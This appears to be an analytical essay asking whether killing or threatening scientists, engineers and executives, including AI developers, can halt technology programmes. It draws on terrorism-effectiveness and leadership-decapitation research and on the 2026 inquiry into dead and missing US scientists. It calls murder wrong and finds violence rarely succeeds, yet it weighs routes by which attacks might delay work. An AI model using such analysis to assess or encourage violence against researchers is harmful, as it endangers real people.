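# Does Targeted Violence Against Technologists Ever Halt a Technology Programme?

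## What it means to halt a programme, and how violence might do it

Governments, militant groups and lone individuals have killed, injured or threatened scientists, engineers and executives to stop their work. Their targets have included weapons designers, builders of nuclear power stations, biologists and, more recently, people who develop artificial intelligence. The attackers have little in common except the assumption that harming the people will stop the work. Whether it ever has is a factual question, separate from the moral one, since murdering a researcher is wrong whether or not it delays anything. The factual question is harder to answer than it looks, partly because "stop" can mean several things.

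### Terms

The word *technologist* covers any scientist, engineer, inventor or executive whose work advances a technology. *Targeted violence* means killing, injuring, abducting or credibly threatening chosen people because of their work. This excludes attacks that did not single out the victim, such as a market bombing that happens to kill a chemist, and attacks motivated by robbery, family quarrels or private grudges.

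A *programme* is an organised effort with a sponsor, a budget and a technical goal. The Manhattan Project was a programme, but the nuclear fission it exploited was not. A programme *halts* if it ends without reaching its goal and the same sponsor does not resume it elsewhere. It is *delayed* if it reaches its goal later than it otherwise would have, and *displaced* if the work stops in one place or team and continues in another. For the first year or so, an outsider may be unable to tell a displaced programme from a halted one, because the laboratory is empty in both cases.

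Ending a project achieves much less than ending a technology. In 1960 Britain cancelled its Blue Streak ballistic missile as a weapon, because costs had climbed and missiles at fixed sites looked too easy to destroy before launch. This halted the project, but by the end of 1962 Britain had agreed to buy Polaris missiles from the United States, and Blue Streak later became the first stage of a European satellite launcher. To end a technology, an attacker would have to stop every sponsor who wants it, including those who have not started yet.

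### Five routes from violence to a halt

An attack can end a programme only indirectly, by leading the sponsor to abandon it or by leaving the people doing the work unable or unwilling to carry on. This could happen in roughly five ways.

*Coercion* uses harm, or the threat of it, to make the programme's sponsor, a government or company, change its decision. The victims can be entirely replaceable, because coercion depends on what the sponsor expects to suffer if it continues. The sponsor also has to believe that the attacker will stop if it gives way, and not go on to make another demand.

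*Removal of a leader*, which political scientists call decapitation, means killing or capturing the head of an organisation to weaken or end it. It can only work if the leader did something no deputy could take over, such as holding together a coalition of funders who dislike each other.

*Loss of expertise* concerns skill rather than authority. Some of what a specialist knows is *tacit knowledge*, learned by doing and by working alongside others, which documents do not fully capture. *11 U.S. Nuclear & Aerospace Scientists Dead or Missing* (2026), an opinion piece in the EurAsian Times, attributes Israel's killing of Iranian nuclear scientists to the reasoning that a state can replace equipment easily but people only with difficulty. That is too strong as a general rule, because the difficulty of replacing a specialist depends largely on how many other people have the same skill and how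 much of it the specialist had already passed on.

*Intimidation* works by frightening the survivors. Colleagues resign or students choose another subject because others in the field were attacked or threatened, which is known as a *chilling effect*. The victims need not have been important to the programme.

Violence might also work through *publicity*. The attacker wants an audience for an idea, and hopes that voters, legislators or future recruits will turn against the technology. This is the slowest route, and the only one aimed mainly at a technology rather than at one sponsor's programme. It is also the most likely to backfire on the attacker's own side, because an attack can make every critic of the technology look dangerous. Scholars of social movements call the help or harm that a movement's extreme wing does to its moderate wing a *radical flank effect*.

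One killing can work by several of these routes at once, but some are hard to combine. A killing that nobody claims may remove a skill and frighten colleagues, but it is a poor way to coerce a sponsor because it comes with no clear demand. The routes also have different signs: a coerced sponsor announces a change of policy, lost expertise would lead to failed tests and missed dates despite continued funding, and intimidation would lead to resignations and unfilled posts. Evidence that one route fails therefore does not settle whether the other four do.

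Attacks on people also differ from sabotage of equipment. Investigators can count wrecked machines and find out the price and delivery time of replacements, but they cannot measure the loss of an engineer's judgement this way. However, an engineer, unlike a machine, may have spent twenty years training people who can take over. The largest difference is probably in how everyone else reacts. People mourn a colleague as they would not mourn equipment, and the reaction can hinder or help the programme. Staff may quit or work harder, and a sponsor that was losing interest may decide that the programme is now a matter of national honour.

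### The arithmetic of delay

A simple formula shows why the reaction matters so much. Suppose that a programme has *T* years of work left at its old pace. An attack stops the work for *s* years. When work resumes, it runs at *k* times the old pace, so the remainder takes *T*/*k* years instead of *T*. Subtracting the time the programme would have needed anyway gives:

delay = *s* + *T*/*k* − *T*

If a programme has five years left and stops for six months, then *T* = 5 and *s* = 0.5. If the loss also leaves the team permanently 5% slower, *k* is 0.95 and the delay is 0.5 + 5.26 − 5, or about 0.76 years. That is roughly nine months, six from the stoppage and three from the slower pace.

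Now suppose the sponsor responds by spending more, and the team ends up 15% faster than before. With *k* = 1.15, the sum is 0.5 + 4.35 − 5, or about −0.15 years. The programme finishes around two months early, despite losing half a year.

The break-even pace is *T*/(*T* − *s*). In this example it is 1.11, so an 11% speed-up cancels a six-month stoppage. With ten years left, a 5% speed-up would be enough. With only one year left, the team would have to double its pace, which few sponsors could achieve however much they spent. A stoppage is therefore hardest to make up late in a programme, while a permanent loss of pace does the most damage early, when more work remains.

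The formula assumes that the new pace lasts until the end, but it may not. Replacements learn the job, and emergency budgets run out. If the changed pace lasts only *d* years before the old one returns, and the work is still unfinished by then, the delay becomes *s* + (1 − *k*)*d*. After the same stoppage, two years at 0.95 gives a delay of 0.6 years. Two years at 1.15 gives 0.2 years, so the extra spending no longer makes up the lost time; that would take about three years and four months. A halt is the extreme case in which *k* falls to zero and stays there, so no stoppage of finite length counts as one.

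### The counterfactual problem

Nobody observes *T*, because it belongs to the *counterfactual*, what would have happened to the programme without the violence. Large technical projects routinely miss their own forecasts by a year or more, so a delay of nine months is very hard to detect. An analyst who is unsure of *T* by a year either way cannot say confidently whether the attack in the example above slowed the programme or sped it up.

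Programmes also end because costs rise, designs fail, governments fall or a rival product turns out to be better. If someone had murdered a Blue Streak engineer in 1959, the cancellation a few months later would look like the result of the murder. It is also hard to separate the effect of violence from other causes in real cases. The killings at the Lemóniz nuclear plant in Spain's Basque Country took place alongside a mass protest, and assassins killed Iranian nuclear scientists while sanctions, cyberattacks and strikes on facilities were also hitting the country's programme.

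Attackers also do not choose their targets at random. A state that wants to hold back a rival's weapon will tend to attack the programme closest to success. If that programme then succeeds, the violence looks useless, even if it delayed the programme by a year. A militant group may prefer a project that is already unpopular and short of money, where almost anything the group does will seem to work. These biases run in opposite directions, so no standard correction exists for a simple count of attacked programmes that later ended.

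Secrecy makes it harder to tell whether an attack slowed a programme. Weapons programmes leave poor records, and the people who talk about them have reasons to distort what happened. A sponsor may hide the damage, or blame assassins for a delay that its engineers caused. The attackers would like to believe that the operation was worth the risk. The most useful evidence is a schedule that the programme's planners drew up before the attack, or internal papers recording why the sponsor gave up. A similar programme that nobody attacked can serve as a comparison. Without any of these, a slowdown after a killing doesn't show that the killing caused it.

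### The 2026 inquiry into dead and missing American scientists

The first step in assessing how targeted violence affected a programme is to establish that the violence happened and was targeted. A recent American case shows how easily people skip this step.

On 20 April 2026 the House Oversight Committee (2026), the main investigative committee of the US House of Representatives, asked the FBI for a briefing on at least ten people with ties to nuclear or rocket work who had died or vanished. The committee said it was relying on "unconfirmed public reporting", and its footnotes cite the *Daily Mail*, the *New York Post* and *The Hill*. It also wrote to NASA and the secretaries of energy and defense, according to Axios' *What to know about the missing scientists alarming Congress* (2026). Representative Eric Burlison, who signed the FBI letter, said the cases had "all the hallmarks of a foreign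 operation", Island Times reported. The energy secretary had already confirmed a coordinated federal investigation (Ma, 2026), and the FBI took the lead.

The most useful case-by-case account is CBS News' *FBI investigating deaths and disappearances of staff at secretive government laboratories*. Its ten cases are five deaths, four disappearances in New Mexico and the disappearance of a hiker in California. Two of the deaths were homicides. Nuno Loureiro, a fusion physicist at MIT, comes closest to the definition, since his killer plainly chose him. But investigators identified the killer as a former classmate from Portugal, who had also carried out a mass shooting at Brown University. On 29 April the FBI and the US attorney for Massachusetts said he had acted alone, probably out of dissatisfaction with his own social and professional life. Loureiro's success may well have fed the grudge,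 but there is no sign that the killer wanted fusion research to stop.

The other homicide victim, Carl Grillmair, was a Caltech astrophysicist who studied distant planets and the structure of galaxies, so he was not an obvious target for a hostile state. Prosecutors have charged a 29-year-old man with his murder. In New Mexico, an official in the county where a retired Air Force general disappeared told CBS News that investigators had found no evidence of foul play. The other three people on the New Mexico part of the list were a property custodian, a retired construction foreman and an administrative assistant, whose remains the authorities identified at the end of May.

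Joseph Rodgers, who works on nuclear issues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told CBS News that he would be more suspicious if everyone had worked on one project or weapons system. Grey Dynamics' *Dead and Missing U.S. Scientists*, an analysis by a private intelligence firm, similarly argues that the fields are unrelated and the levels of access vary too widely to fit coordinated targeting. The closest thing to a link is a reported professional tie between the general and the missing hiker, an aerospace engineer, through an Air Force-funded research programme in the early 2000s. That tie is a reason to check, which the FBI said it was doing, but it is not evidence that the same attacker targeted both.

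The cases could well be coincidence, though one speaker quoted by PolitiFact called ten in two years "too much to be coincidence". The facilities concerned employ more than 20,000 people between them, by CBS News' count. Even at a death rate of one in a thousand a year, far below the average for American adults of working age, about 60 people in a workforce of that size would die in three years. The list also included retirees and people who had never worked at those sites, and it grew to at least a dozen names and then to 13. With so many people to draw from and such loose criteria, someone could be expected to assemble a list like this.

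No one has shown a common cause for any two of the cases. The FBI said it had no evidence connecting them, according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Says No Proof of Link in Cases of Missing And Dead*. Phillips (2026), in *FBI to deliver ‘final report’ on missing scientists ‘shortly’ amid growing scrutiny*, reported that FBI director Kash Patel doubted that all the cases were connected and promised a final report "in short order". The next day President Trump said that there was "not much of a connection", according to LatestLY. As of early December 2026, the bureau does not appear to have published the report.

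Suppose, though, that a foreign state had killed all ten. Scott Roecker of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear security, told CBS News that Iran could achieve nothing strategic by killing 10 or 20 American nuclear scientists, because the United States has thousands of them. His argument addresses the loss of expertise but not intimidation. EurAsian Times argued that the investigation alone was enough to spread fear among scientists on sensitive projects. The article offers no evidence that anyone has left such work, but the mechanism is plausible, because people can be frightened away by a threat they believe in even if it isn't real.

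## Coercion: does terrorism win the policies it demands?

Coercion is the best studied of the five routes, because groups that want something from a government usually announce it, and outsiders can check later whether they got it. Most of the research concerns terrorism, which political scientists tend to define as violence by non-state groups against civilians for political ends. These studies cover the largest record there is of people killing to change a policy, but hardly any of them concern technology. The groups studied mostly wanted land or a different regime, so their record is only indirect evidence about whether violence could get a laboratory closed.

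### Why terrorism ought to work

The argument that terrorism should succeed comes from bargaining theory. A government under attack compares two costs. If it refuses the demand, it expects to suffer some amount of harm, *H*. If it gives way, it loses the policy, which is worth *V* to it, and also some reputation, *R*, because other groups may conclude that they can push it around too. Giving way ends the attacks only with probability *q*, so the government must still expect harm of (1 − *q*)*H*. Giving way is therefore the cheaper choice when:

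*qH* > *V* + *R*

Violence raises *H*, so on this view it should raise the odds of a concession. The political scientist Max Abrahms (2013), who rejects the theory, describes two signals that violence is supposed to send. Attackers show their determination by accepting heavy losses themselves, and the harm they inflict shows the government what to expect if it refuses.

*The Strategic Logic of Suicide Terrorism* (Pape 2003) made the best-known empirical case for this view. Pape catalogued all 187 suicide attacks from 1980 to 2001 and found that nearly every one belonged to an organised campaign for territory. He argued that a group too weak to conquer anything can only punish, and that a suicide attack makes the threat of further punishment easy to believe. He judged that six of the eleven campaigns he assessed won significant policy changes. His 2005 book *Dying to Win* raised the count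 to seven of thirteen, according to a 2014 essay in E-International Relations.

Pape's success rate of more than half, which would be remarkable for any method of coercion, rests on a fragile count. Ten of the eleven campaigns were against Israel, Sri Lanka or Turkey. Pape counted Israel's limited withdrawals from parts of Gaza and the West Bank in 1994 as two victories, although the number of Israeli settlers rose steeply over the same period. He also left out ongoing campaigns. Assaf Moghadam, another scholar of suicide attacks, calculated that counting those as failures lowers the success rate to 24%.

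*Design, Inference, and the Strategic Logic of Suicide Terrorism* (Ashworth, Clinton and colleagues, 2008) points out that Pape's data contain only cases in which groups used suicide attacks, so they cannot show why groups adopt the tactic. The data also include no similar campaigns without suicide attacks, which weakens the claim that such attacks work.

### Three successes in 42

Max Abrahms made a broader count in his 2006 article *Why Terrorism Does Not Work*. He took all 28 groups that the US State Department had designated as foreign terrorist organisations since 2001, used standard reference works to identify 42 policy objectives, and compared each objective with the outcome. He recorded a "total success" if the group got everything it had demanded and "no success" if it made no perceptible progress, with "partial" and "limited" successes in between.

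Abrahms scored the groups generously. He counted partial successes as successes and limited ones as neither success nor failure. He credited every gain to terrorism, even where a peace process might explain it, and deducted nothing for reprisals that set a group back. The groups still succeeded in only three of 42 cases, or 7%. Counting the limited successes raises the figure to 17%. For comparison, he cites a leading study in which economic sanctions, which few people consider a strong tool, succeeded 34% of the time.

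Sorting his list by the kind of demand gives this picture:

| What the group wanted | Objectives | Total or partial success | Limited success | No success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Territory, or the removal of foreign troops | 8 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| A new political system, or the destruction of a state | 25 | 0 | 3 | 22 |
| Something else, such as breaking an alliance | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| All | 42 | 3 | 4 | 35 |

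Two of the three successes belong to Hezbollah, the Lebanese Shiite group, which drove out international peacekeepers in 1984 and Israeli forces in 2000. The third belongs to the Tamil Tigers, who controlled parts of Sri Lanka from 1990 until the Sri Lankan army destroyed them in 2009. Groups that attacked mainly military targets, as both of these did, achieved three of their 14 objectives, while groups that attacked mainly civilians achieved none of their 28.

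Abrahms sensibly based the 7% on an official list so that he could not pick famous victories, but the list has its own bias. It covers groups that were still active in 2001, so it leaves out any that had won and disbanded decades earlier, such as the Jewish underground in British-ruled Palestine. The review chapter *The effectiveness of terrorism* draws on Bruce Hoffman's history of that campaign, in which he credits the violence with helping to persuade Britain to leave. By then Britain was short of money after the Second World War, under American pressure and losing interest in staying, so *V* in the formula was already falling.

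Another objection is that judging a group by its maximal demands counts it as a failure even when it wins something its supporters value. Abrahms replies that terrorists usually want much the same things as moderates on their side, and differ mainly in thinking that violence will get them. That may be true of many separatists, but his method still misses smaller demands. His table lists ETA, the armed Basque separatist group, only once, for failing to win a Basque state. It omits ETA's demand for an end to the Lemóniz nuclear plant, so it doesn't record whatever the group's killings there achieved.

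Abrahms also excluded intermediate goals such as attention, which he accepts terrorism often achieves. Palestinian gunmen took Israeli athletes hostage at the 1972 Munich Olympics, and eleven Israelis died. Two years later Yasser Arafat, the leader of the Palestine Liberation Organization, addressed the UN General Assembly, but Israel had not changed any of its policies. Someone who attacks a technologist to get people talking about a technology may well succeed, but the attack would still count as a failure in a study of concessions.

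### Why the harm drowns out the demand

Abrahms explains the poor record with correspondent inference theory, an idea from social psychology that Edward Jones developed in the 1960s and 1970s. According to the theory, people tend to infer what someone wanted from the effects of what they did. In Jones's example, a boy sees his mother close a door, notices that the room has become quieter and concludes that she wanted quiet. Abrahms argues that the public interprets terrorism the same way. The visible effects of a bombing are dead civilians, fear and lost liberties, so people conclude that the bombers want to destroy their society, whatever the bombers say they want.

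This weakens the bargaining argument by lowering *q*, the chance that conceding will bring peace. A government that believes its enemy wants to destroy it sees little point in handing over a province, because if *q* is close to zero, even a great deal of harm won't make a concession worthwhile.

His main evidence comes from Russia. During the first Chechen war, from 1994 to 1996, about 70% of Russians opposed the fighting, and in August 1996 Russia accepted an agreement that left Chechnya nearly independent. In September 1999 bombs in three apartment buildings killed 229 people, and the government blamed Chechens. Afterwards only 15% of Russians believed the Chechens were fighting for independence. Many more said the Chechens wanted to kill Russians or bring the country to its knees. Six months later 73% favoured sending troops further into Chechnya, and 19% preferred talks. In a later poll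 71% still liked the idea of trading land for peace, but most had come to think the Chechens would not keep their word.

The sequence fits the theory, but a month before the bombings, fighters based in Chechnya had invaded the neighbouring Russian republic of Dagestan, which would have hardened opinion anyway. No one has definitively established who planted the bombs, but that matters less to the argument, which depends only on whom Russians blamed.

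The theory fits the bombing of an apartment block better than the murder of an engineer. People who infer an attacker's aims from the effects of the attack might take the killing of a reactor engineer to be about the reactor, and so come closer to understanding the demand. But they could still refuse it, and selective killing also has a poor record. The Greek group 17 November spent 27 years killing chosen diplomats, officials and businessmen. The 2006 table lists two objectives for the group, Marxism in Greece and a break with the United States, and it achieved neither. Those were very large demands, so this one group can't settle whether selective killing works.

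### Better comparisons

Groups that resort to terrorism may fail because they are weak, or because they face governments that would not have conceded to anyone, so a low success rate doesn't prove that terrorism harms a cause. To test whether it does, a researcher needs to compare similar groups that did and did not use terrorism.

*The Political Effectiveness of Terrorism Revisited* (Abrahms, 2012) compares 125 campaigns according to whether the group mostly attacked civilians or security forces. It counts a campaign as a success if the government complied at least partly with at least one demand. The lecture notes *Is Terrorism Effective?* set out the results, though they give the total as 124. They report that 36 of the 60 campaigns against security forces succeeded, compared with one of the 64 against civilians. Groups that waged both kinds of campaign succeeded in 31 of their 46 against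 security forces and in none of their ten against civilians.

This last comparison is the most persuasive because it holds constant a group's distinctive traits, such as its ideology. But it can't rule out that groups turn on civilians when they are already losing, or when they want something no government would give.

The single success against civilians is doubtful. In March 2004 bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed 191 people three days before an election. The Socialists won and withdrew Spanish troops from Iraq, as they had promised before the attack. But the outgoing government had insisted that ETA was responsible, even after ETA denied it, and many voters seem to have punished the government for that. The polls may also have been close enough for the Socialists to win without the attack.

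In *Do Terrorists Win?* (2015), Page Fortna studied 104 rebel groups that fought in civil wars between 1989 and 2004, and compared those that used terrorism with those that did not. Since nearly all rebels kill some civilians, she counted as terrorist only the groups that ran a systematic campaign of indiscriminate violence against public civilian targets to influence a wider audience. None of the groups that used terrorism won its war outright. They were also less likely to reach a negotiated settlement, even after she allowed for differences such as the strength of the rebels, but their wars lasted longer. Terrorism may help a group survive while making it less likely to get what it is fighting for, which would help explain why groups keep using it. Fortna found hints that terrorism does less badly against democracies, but the groups that used it didn't win there either.

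Peter Krause challenged this literature in 2013, arguing that scholars who seemed to disagree had mostly counted different groups by different standards, and that the groups' weakness might explain the failures that others blamed on terrorism. He also thought that researchers should count organisational goals, such as outbidding rivals for recruits, alongside political ones. Abrahms answered that several studies had already controlled for a group's membership, age and outside support, and that terrorism still lowered its chances of success. He added that surveys show voters moving towards hardliners after attacks, and that laboratory experiments, where a real group's weakness can't be the explanation, give similar results. He also asked why terrorist groups remain so small if terrorism attracts recruits.

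Abrahms probably has the stronger case on political goals, but Fortna's result about longer wars gives Krause some support on organisational ones. The evidence on group size is conflicting. In the 2012 data, strong groups did no better than weak ones (29% against 30%), but Seth Jones and Martin Libicki, who studied far more groups for the RAND Corporation, found that size mattered a lot.

Jones and Libicki's *How Terrorist Groups End* (2008) covers 648 groups active between 1968 and 2006, of which 268 had ended by then for reasons other than splintering. Of these, 43% joined the political process, policing ended 40%, and military force ended 7%. The remaining 10% achieved their aims, which is about 4% of all 648 groups. Groups with more than 10,000 members won over a quarter of the time, but those with fewer than 1,000 rarely did. Even when groups won, according to Jones and Libicki, terrorism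 usually had little or nothing to do with the outcome.

### Findings in the other direction

*Rewarding Bad Behavior* (Thomas, 2014) found that terrorism did bring rebels some gains in African civil wars, where they can choose between terrorism and ordinary fighting. The more terrorist attacks a rebel group carried out, the likelier the government was to negotiate with it, and the more concessions the group tended to receive in the following months. This is compatible with Fortna's result, because getting a government to negotiate is much easier than getting a settlement. Audrey Kurth Cronin examined 457 terrorist groups and found that fewer than 18% ever negotiated, and that only around a third of the talks produced an agreement.

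The most careful evidence that terrorism can shift public opinion comes from Israel. In *Does Terrorism Work?* (2010), the economists Eric Gould and Esteban Klor compared how attitudes changed between 1988 and 2006 in places that suffered more and fewer attacks. Israelis became more willing to give up territory after attacks near where they lived. The shift was strongest among people from traditionally right-wing backgrounds. It reversed above a certain number of deaths, but few places reached that level.

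This seems to clash with Claude Berrebi and Klor's finding that attacks around elections push Israelis towards right-wing parties. Gould and Klor reconcile the two by arguing that voters moved to parties on the right while those parties moved towards territorial compromise, so a vote for the right in 2006 did not mean what it had in 1988. If that is correct, studies that treat a swing to the right as proof of a harder line will miss some concessions.

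Gould and Klor's result deserves weight because comparing localities removes many of the differences that distort comparisons between groups. But it concerns attitudes, and a change in attitudes is only one step towards a change in policy. They also did not test whether non-violent pressure would have done more. And the dispute was about land that many Israelis already thought their country might one day trade for peace, so the attacks added pressure on an issue that was already open to political debate.

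### A demand to stop one line of research

Nobody has built a comparable dataset of demands to end a technology programme. There are reasons to expect such demands to succeed either more often or less often than the ones above.

Demands about technology are usually smaller than other terrorist demands, which works in their favour. A government can cancel a reactor and survive, and in the 2006 data limited demands did better than total ones. A programme that is late, expensive and unpopular may be worth so little to its sponsor that almost any further difficulty would end it, though it might have ended soon anyway. But some demands about technology are far larger. The Unabomber wanted industrial society to end, which no government could have granted.

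The main reason to doubt that terrorism can halt a technology programme is the programme's value to its sponsor. Even Pape, the scholar most closely identified with the claim that terrorism works, expects it to win only modest goals. He thinks it unlikely to make states abandon important interests in physical security or national wealth. Governments defend nuclear weapons on grounds of security and nuclear power on grounds of wealth, and many now defend AI on both.

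A promise to stop a research programme is also harder to check than an army's withdrawal from a province, which everyone can see. The government can move the programme to another site, rename it or restart it after a few years. The attackers would have to keep threatening the sponsor to keep the concession, which lowers *q* further because the sponsor gets no lasting peace in exchange.

The nine "something else" objectives in Abrahms's table may be the closest match, because most of them are changes to a particular government policy, such as an alliance. All nine failed, but nine is a small sample. If such demands succeeded a quarter of the time, all nine would still fail about once in thirteen tries. Several also required very large changes, such as ending the relationship between the United States and Israel.

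This research does not cover two kinds of case. The first is a demand on a company. The studies measure concessions by governments, which worry about their authority over a whole country. A firm may care only whether one project is still profitable, and it can drop that project quietly. But it can often call on the police and the state to bear part of the cost of resisting. Legislators have also passed laws to protect targeted businesses, for example after attacks on laboratories.

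The datasets cover only non-state groups, so they also leave out states that kill another country's scientists. A state can apply other pressure, such as sanctions and air strikes, and can offer something in return for compliance. It can also bargain credibly over what happens next, which a militant cell usually can't. The low success rates above are therefore weak evidence about whether a campaign like the one against Iran's nuclear scientists can succeed.

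The evidence still points fairly clearly towards failure for small groups and lone attackers. They are closer in size to the groups that hardly ever won in the RAND data than to Hezbollah, and most technologists are civilians. The studies can't rule out an occasional success against a weak programme, but they make it unreasonable for an attacker to expect one.

### What happens to the rest of the movement

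An attack that fails to coerce can still affect peaceful campaigners who share its aim. In the 1980s, while studying the American civil rights movement, the sociologist Herbert Haines named the influence of radicals on a movement's moderates the radical flank effect. He found that donations to moderate Black organisations grew as more radical ones rose to prominence, which suggested that white donors had come to prefer the moderates. The effect was positive in this case, but it is negative when radicals discredit the moderates.

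In an experiment reported in *Does Violent Protest Backfire?* (2018), Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg had about 800 participants read accounts of a confrontation between white nationalists and anti-racist counter-protesters. When the anti-racists used violence, readers thought them less reasonable, identified with them less and supported them less, while support for the white nationalists rose. Violence by the white nationalists did them little further damage, apparently because readers already thought badly of them.

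Their later paper, *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (2022), reports two experiments with 2,772 participants, one on animal rights and one on climate change. Participants judged a moderate group after reading about another group in the same movement. When the other group used tactics such as property destruction or violence, the moderates gained support because they looked less radical by contrast. A radical agenda without radical tactics did not have this effect.

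The two papers' findings are compatible. Violence hurts the group that commits it, but it can help a different group if readers can tell the two apart. The experimenters made that easy by describing the factions separately and holding everything about the moderates constant. Outside an experiment, opponents will try to link the moderates to the attackers, and journalists may question the moderates about little besides the violence for weeks. The later experiments also measured support for a faction, which may not lead to the policy the faction wants.

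Studies of real events have also produced mixed results. In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), the political scientist Omar Wasow examined Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. The Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5% in counties near non-violent protests. To estimate the effect of violent protests, he used rainfall in April 1968, after the murder of Martin Luther King. Rain kept people indoors in some places but not others, for reasons unrelated to politics, so its effect was rather like assigning unrest at random. He estimated that the violence moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9%, probably enough to decide that year's election.

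Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands found the opposite after the 1992 Los Angeles riot. Support for liberal policies rose in the next local vote, mainly because the riot mobilised Black and white voters. The setting probably explains much of the difference. Los Angeles already had many sympathetic voters who could turn out, while the 1968 election was national and one of the main candidates campaigned on law and order.

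Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock compared 106 mass non-violent campaigns from 1900 to 2006, some of which had an armed group fighting for the same cause at the same time. Armed groups had no consistent direct effect on whether the campaigns succeeded. But campaigns with an armed counterpart drew fewer participants, and campaigns with fewer participants did worse. Chenoweth and Schock concluded that armed groups tend to harm these campaigns indirectly.

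In an organised movement, armed groups could in principle help moderates who have some authority over them, since a government may prefer to make a deal with people who can stop the violence. Critics of a technology have no authority over a stranger who kills a researcher, so they can't offer the government an end to the killing.

Riots and civil wars are also a poor guide to the murder of a technologist in that they involve many people. Thousands took part in the Los Angeles riots, so an observer could reasonably infer that many of them had a grievance, whereas a lone killing is no evidence that anyone else shares the killer's. The loss of participants that Chenoweth and Schock found could be especially damaging here, because some of the most persuasive critics of a technology work on it, and an attack on their colleagues gives them a strong reason to keep quiet.

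## Decapitation: does killing a leader end an organisation?

Unlike coercion, decapitation removes one of the people who run a programme. Most research on it concerns governments that killed or arrested the leaders of terrorist and insurgent groups. The attackers in these studies were therefore usually far stronger than the people who threaten technologists, and the organisations they targeted were quite unlike laboratories.

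An organisation that loses its leader may end, weaken or change course. Researchers usually infer that an armed group has ended when it has made no attacks for a long time. A weakened group carries on with less capacity, so it might make fewer attacks or kill fewer people. A group changes course when the new leader wants something different, such as peace talks or a more violent campaign. Only the first outcome resembles halting a technology programme, and even then another organisation may take over the work.

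### Do groups that lose a leader end sooner?

Jenna Jordan's *When Heads Roll* (2009) makes the best-known sceptical case. She examined 298 killings and arrests of leaders from 1945 to 2004, and counted one as a success if the group was then inactive for two years, according to University of Chicago Magazine's *Rethinking the rolling heads*. Her most quoted result is that 53% of the groups that lost a leader collapsed, compared with 70% of those that never lost one, as given in The Dish's *Cutting The Head Off The Snake* (2011). The Wilson Quarterly (2010) reports that 54% of groups with fewer than 25 members collapsed, but only 9% of those with more than 10,000 did, and no group that had lasted 40 years or more.

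Groups that lost a leader would look durable whatever the loss did to them, for two reasons. Governments hunt hardest for the leaders of large and dangerous groups, while a tiny group that breaks up within a year may never attract a serious attempt. A group that lasts 30 years also gives its enemies 30 years to catch its leader. The 53% and the 70% therefore don't show that losing a leader helps a group survive.

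Bryan Price's *Targeting Top Terrorists* (2012) accounts for time by using survival analysis, which medical researchers use to compare treatments. The method estimates how likely an active group is to end in the next year, and how much losing a leader changes that risk. The data cover 207 groups active between 1970 and 2008, nearly all of which had carried out at least four attacks and killed someone. Groups that had lost a leader were 3.6 to 6.7 times as likely to end as those that had not, depending on whether Price assumed the effect lasted one year, two years or indefinitely. If a group had a 4% chance of ending in an ordinary year, a ratio of 3.6 would raise that chance to about 14%.

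The effect was largest in young groups. Price's estimate of the ratio is:

ratio = *e*^(2.17 − 0.073*t*)

Here *t* is roughly the group's age in years. The ratio starts at about 8.8 and halves in the first ten years. By this formula it is still about two after 20 years, but Price thinks the true effect may have disappeared by then.

Even Price's raw totals show the opposite pattern from Jordan's. Of the 131 groups that lost a leader, 93 ended (71%), compared with 44 of the other 76 (58%). But only 40 of the 131 ended within two years, so a two-year test would miss most of the endings Price counts. He compares such a test to judging chemotherapy by its early side effects. His longer period makes the cause harder to identify, because a group that disbands nine years after its leader's arrest may have done so for many other reasons.

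Price also checked whether the groups that lost leaders were simply badly run. Leaders' deaths from illness or accidents help test this because they don't indicate that a group is failing. Groups whose leaders died this way were about 2.5 times as likely to end as others, though none ended in the year of the death. This estimate rests on fewer than 20 cases and falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. Resignations and expulsions also raised the risk, by amounts that Price could not distinguish from the effect of a killing or arrest. That suggests any change of leader is dangerous for these groups, but leaders may also resign because their group is already falling apart.

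### Comparing hits with near misses

Suppose governments mostly strike at groups that are already collapsing, half of which would end within a year anyway. An analyst who looks only at successful strikes will see half of the groups end and credit the strikes. Comparing them with groups whose leaders escaped would show that half of those also ended, so killing the leaders made no difference.

The near-miss method compares attempts that killed a leader with attempts that failed. Governments choose when to go after a leader, so groups that face an attempt differ from groups that don't. But once an attempt is under way, luck helps decide whether the leader survives. In November 1939, Adolf Hitler ended a speech in Munich early and left the hall minutes before a bomb killed eight people. If luck decides enough of these cases, the leaders who died and the leaders who escaped were running similar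 organisations at similar moments. Any later difference between those organisations is then a fair estimate of the effect of losing a leader.

Patrick Johnston, in *Does Decapitation Work?* (2012), applied the method to 90 campaigns by governments against insurgents between 1975 and 2003. He found 118 attempts to kill or capture a top leader, of which 46 succeeded. A campaign was 27 percentage points more likely to end in a year when an attempt succeeded than in a year when one failed, and the government was 32 points more likely to win. These are large effects, since the average campaign had only about a 9% chance of ending in any given year. But most insurgencies outlasted the year in which they lost their leader. The Armed Islamic Group, which fought the Algerian government, lost a leader five times between 1992 and 2002, by his count.

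Outcomes could also differ between successful and failed attempts because the failures made things worse, for example by angering the population. Johnston therefore compared both with similar years in which the government made no attempt. Successful attempts accounted for nearly all of the difference, and failed ones had no detectable effect. He also found fewer deaths and attacks after a leader's removal, but only once he allowed for differences between regions and types of operation.

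The method depends on successful and failed attempts having been made under similar conditions. Johnston checked this and found similar levels of national income, democracy and military manpower, and similar terrain. The main difference was that the countries where attempts succeeded tended to have larger populations. None of these checks measures how well the war was going. A government that is winning probably has more informers, and its enemy has fewer places to hide, so its attempts may succeed more often. Johnston's list of removals includes Velupillai Prabhakaran, the leader of the Tamil Tigers, whom the Sri Lankan army killed in the last days of the war in 2009, when it had already trapped what was left of his forces. His death was at least as much a result of the victory as a cause of it.

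Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken had already used near misses to study heads of state in *Hit or Miss?* (2009). They collected assassination attempts on national leaders from 1875 to 2004, and about a quarter of the serious ones killed the leader. A move to democracy was 13 percentage points more likely after an autocrat was killed than after one escaped. Later changes of leader were also more likely to follow regular procedures, and the difference remained ten years later. Neither effect appeared when the target led a democracy. Weaker evidence suggested that a leader's death intensified small conflicts and perhaps shortened large ones.

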